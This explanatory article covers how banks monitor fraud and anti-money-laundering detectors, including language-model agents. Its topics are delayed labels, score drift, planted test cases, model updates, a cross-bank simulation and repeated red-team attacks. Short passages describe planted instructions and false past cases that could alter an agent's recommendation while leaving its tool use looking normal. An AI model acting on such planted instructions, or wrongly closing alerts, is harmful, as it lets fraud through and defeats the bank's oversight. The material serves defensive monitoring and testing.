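A language model can sometimes detect a new attack without retraining. In the eighth week of Tan and colleagues' SR-Fraud test, a coordinated attack produced 206 small frauds. Periodic retraining raised CatBoost's recall on these by only 9 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which compared each payment with the user's recent ones, had recall 38 points above the original CatBoost model's. On 55 high-value frauds, however, Sonnet's recall was 16 points below CatBoost's. Adding the weekly rules raised it to 11 points above CatBoost's, so the language model's results alone were a poor predictor of the full system's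 performance.

### Why late labels hide the decline

Fraud labels often arrive one to six months after the payment (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*). If a detector starts to fail on 1 March and labels take three months, a bank that relies on them will first see evidence of the failure in June. A bank may never get such evidence about a laundering detector.

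Many firms monitor the model's inputs and scores because these are available immediately. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) tested four such monitors on 1.37 million Lending Club loans. When the test changed which loans defaulted but left the loan details alone, none of the monitors' readings changed, because the monitors don't use outcomes. In Solozobov's *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), similar monitors detected every simulated change in the details of IEEE-CIS payments but again missed changes in outcomes alone.

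This blind spot matters more in fraud than in most fields because offenders try to make bad payments look like good ones. If they succeed completely, they cause concept drift without changing the inputs in any way a monitor would detect.

Sethi and colleagues at Mastercard use a second model to predict when the fraud detector will be wrong. They train the detector on data from early months and the second model on the detector's mistakes in later months. The second model estimates how many mistakes the detector is making on recent payments that have no labels yet. An alarm sounds if, for example, estimated false positives rise to more than 1.25 times their usual level.

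Monitoring a fraud detector with a second model trained on its past mistakes reportedly worked better than statistical tests on two of Mastercard's own datasets. One of the method's three alarms is harder to use because it tracks the share of fraud losses that the detector catches. The published formula divides by the total value of actual fraud, which the firm doesn't know until the labels arrive. A new method of fraud could also fool both models, and banks rarely have a reliable list of past mistakes on laundering to train the second one.

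### Signals a bank can watch

A bank can still learn something from the scores. A common measure is the population stability index, or PSI, which compares the share of cases in each score group with the share in an earlier period:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

In the earlier calibration example, a model gave low scores to 800 of 1,000 alerts, middling scores to 150 and high scores to 50. Suppose a month later the numbers are 900, 80 and 20. The PSI is 0.012 + 0.044 + 0.027, or about 0.08. Firms often treat only a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift, so this change would not trigger an alarm. Yet high-scoring alerts have fallen by 60%, and the bank is automatically closing 100 more alerts. Solozobov notes that the 0.2 convention has no theoretical basis. A bank would do better to watch the score groups next to its own thresholds and set the alarm by how much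 those groups normally vary.

The share of alerts that the agent closes is easier to understand. A sudden rise could mean that there is less crime or that the agent is closing alerts it should escalate, and a bank should find out which. A bank should also investigate when a system produces no alerts, as happened with Starling's sanctions screening.

The override rate, or how often analysts reject the agent's recommendations, is ambiguous too. If it falls from 5% to 1%, the agent may have improved, or the analysts may have stopped checking. How long analysts spend on each case, and whether they open the original records, can help show which happened.

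Probing can show up as a cluster of payments that score just below the threshold. Suppose a bank stops payments that score 60 or more, and about 200 a day normally score between 55 and 59. That count would usually vary by no more than about 30 by chance, so 320 in one day needs an explanation. The cause could be payday, but the rise is more worrying if many of the payments go to the same recipient, or if each follows a refusal and is slightly smaller than the last. An offender who rehearses on a surrogate model leaves no such trail, because the failed attempts never reach the bank.

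The bank can also log the tools an agent uses. Warning signs include closing an alert after a single look-up, repeated searches that find nothing, and attempts to use a tool that the task doesn't require. A change in the weekly average is a stronger warning than one odd case, since Khatchadourian found that the same model often makes different look-ups on the same alert. A planted instruction that alters only the final recommendation could leave tool use looking normal.

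### After a model or prompt changes

Changing models can change how many payments a bank blocks. When Tan and colleagues gave models only the current transaction, Sonnet 4.6 blocked 2.2% of the payments in their sample and GPT-5.4 blocked 10.3%. A bank that switched from Sonnet 4.6 to GPT-5.4 and kept the same cut-off would have blocked nearly five times as many payments.

Changing the prompt text can have an even larger effect. In another version of the test, the models wrote themselves free-text lessons from past mistakes each week. GPT-5.4 blocked 41.4% of payments with these lessons and 8.6% without them. A bank that lets an agent write its own lessons should test each new set as it would any other update.

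A provider may change a model without telling its customers. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests how well models check citations, ran two Anthropic models in May 2026 and again in September with the same model names, prompt and settings. It reports the differences in results as "endpoint drift". Some of the differences could be ordinary variation between runs, but they are still a reason to repeat tests on a schedule as well as after announced updates.

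One safe way to test an update is to run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 alerts and act only on the old version's decisions. People then review the alerts on which the two versions' decisions differ. The bank should also run the old version twice to see how often its decisions change between runs. If they change on 30 alerts and the new version differs from the old on 35, the update has probably changed little. If the new version differs on 120, the update has changed a lot. The comparison can't reveal alerts that both versions wrongly close, so the bank still needs to audit closed alerts at random.

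### Planting cases with known answers

Suppose a bank plants 50 suspicious cases among its alerts each week and counts how many the agent wrongly closes. It considers a miss rate of 2% acceptable and sounds an alarm at four or more misses. If the agent misses each case with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(alarm) = 1 − Σ C(50, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 3

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from 50.

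| True miss rate | Average misses per week | Chance of an alarm in one week | Chance of at least one alarm in four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 2% | 7% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 24% | 67% |
| 10% | 5 | 75% | More than 99% |

At a 2% miss rate, the bank would get about one false alarm a year. At 10%, the alarm would probably sound in the first week. A rise to 5% would take about four weeks to detect on average.

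The bank could also add up the misses over four weeks and raise an alarm at nine or more out of 200. This would detect a 5% miss rate about as often as four weekly tests would, with a 2% chance of a false alarm instead of 7%. It would be slow to reveal a sudden failure, though, so the bank might use both methods.

The test cases a bank plants have to look real, and the bank must keep them out of the retrieval store, where the agent could find the answers. The bank should also plant some harmless cases, because an agent that escalated everything would catch every suspicious one. If the bank inserts the cases as alerts, it tests the agent but not the detector that decides which payments become alerts.

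If a bank plants 50 test cases a week, the agent escalates nearly all of them, and analysts spend 20 minutes on each, the test takes almost 17 hours of staff time a week. The bank learns whether analysts recognise the planted cases as suspicious, provided they don't know which ones are planted. Someone must remove the planted cases before they reach the authorities in a suspicious activity report.

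If a bank plants similar test cases every week and its system starts missing more of them, the system has changed. These tests won't reveal whether offenders have adopted new methods, because the planted cases use old ones, mostly taken from launderers who were caught. Artificial cases don't fully solve this problem. The FCA's *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering* describes a dataset based on British retail banking, with added laundering scenarios that resemble those already observed in financial markets. Investigators can invent new schemes for the test, but offenders may come up with different ones.

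### What a view across banks adds

A simulation by the Bank of England and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, suggests how much harder new laundering methods are to detect. *Project Hertha* created 1.8 million artificial accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions over a year. The team added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types and trained detectors on only seven of the types.

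Each detector flagged the 1% of accounts it rated riskiest. The banks' own detectors found 52% of the illicit accounts in familiar types of scheme but 33% in the three unfamiliar types. A bank that tested its detector by planting only familiar cases would therefore overestimate how well it works on unfamiliar ones. The three unfamiliar types may also have been harder to detect for other reasons, so their newness may not explain the whole gap.

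A detector that looked for anything unusual in the payment system's data found 5% of the accounts involved in unfamiliar schemes, while one trained on past examples of other types of scheme found 31%.

The project's main question was whether the operator of a payment system could help banks, since it handles transfers between all of them. Suppose a launderer sends €3,000 to each of 20 accounts spread across eight banks, and each account forwards the money to the same person at a ninth bank. Each of the eight banks sees only two or three customers receive a modest sum and send it on, while the operator can see the money split up and come back together.

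The operator knew only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and a code for each account. It gave every account a risk score, which the banks added to the information their own detectors used.

| Share of illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks with the payment system's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar schemes | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| Unfamiliar schemes | 33% | 31% | 41% |
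| All schemes | 44% | 39% | 49% |

With the operator's help, the banks found 12% more illicit accounts overall, which raised the share detected by five percentage points, and 26% more in unfamiliar schemes. More than half the illicit accounts still went undetected. The operator did worse than the banks when working alone because it could not see cash, other payment methods or customers' files.

A view of payments across banks is most useful against launderers who spread their money among several banks. Such a launderer can make each payment look harmless to the bank that handles it, but also has to disguise the connections between accounts, which might require more accounts, longer delays or a switch to cash. In Project Hertha, the wider view helped most with schemes that used many accounts at different banks, and much less with those that mixed several payment methods.

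The team based the schemes on expert advice and fixed them in advance, so the simulated launderers could not respond to the new detector. The data included no business accounts. A real payment system would need banks to report the outcomes of their investigations. The project did not analyse the legal problems of sharing risk scores, including the danger of tipping off a customer. None of the detectors in the reported results was a language model.

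### Attacking the system repeatedly

A bank can look for new weaknesses by paying people to attack a copy of its system. Gabani found no published test that combined several kinds of attack on a complete fraud-review system, and proposed one in which the attackers adapt over repeated rounds. They would try planting instructions and false past cases, and the bank would measure how often each kind of attack succeeds and whether its fixes help.

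Some attacks should stay the same in every round of testing, so that the bank notices if an old weakness returns. Others should adapt to the defences, because Ma and colleagues found that filters do much worse against attacks that adapt. The testers should attack the whole process, using only the means an offender would have.

The bank should repeat the exercise when it changes the model, the instructions, the tools or the data the agent can read. An exercise that finds no problems is weaker evidence than a random audit that finds none, because the next attacker may think of something the testers did not.

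### What to do when an alarm sounds

Solozobov lists several responses to an alarm: more manual review, a stricter policy, committee review, or a return to the previous version. The right response depends on the cause. If the agent starts to miss planted cases, the bank can run the previous version on the same cases. If that version still catches them, the update is probably at fault and the bank can reverse it. If the problem is a new laundering method, the previous version is likely to miss it too, so the bank needs people to investigate and perhaps a new rule.

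Sending every alert to people is difficult if the bank has already cut its staff. In the earlier staffing example, three analysts reviewed the 51 daily alerts that the agent did not close. If the bank switched off the agent, the analysts could handle only 54 of the 255 alerts a day, and the backlog would reach about 1,000 after a working week. The bank needs to arrange extra trained staff in advance. Until they arrive, it can use a conventional model to decide which alerts people should see first, but it should leave the others open.

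Card payments can't wait for a person to review them. If a language model that helps to score them has to be taken out of use, the bank can fall back on its conventional detector and fixed rules, provided it has kept both up to date. The bank should practise switching to them before it has to.

Switching off a faulty agent doesn't correct the decisions it has already made. At 204 closures a day, a fault that lasted five working days would affect up to 1,020 closed alerts. The bank should re-examine them with a different method, starting with the riskiest, and go further back if it can't tell when the fault began.

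An offender could also set off an alarm on purpose, for example by sending a burst of payments just below the threshold, to try to overwhelm the analysts or force the bank back to weaker rules. A fallback that automatically closed alerts to clear the backlog would help the offender.
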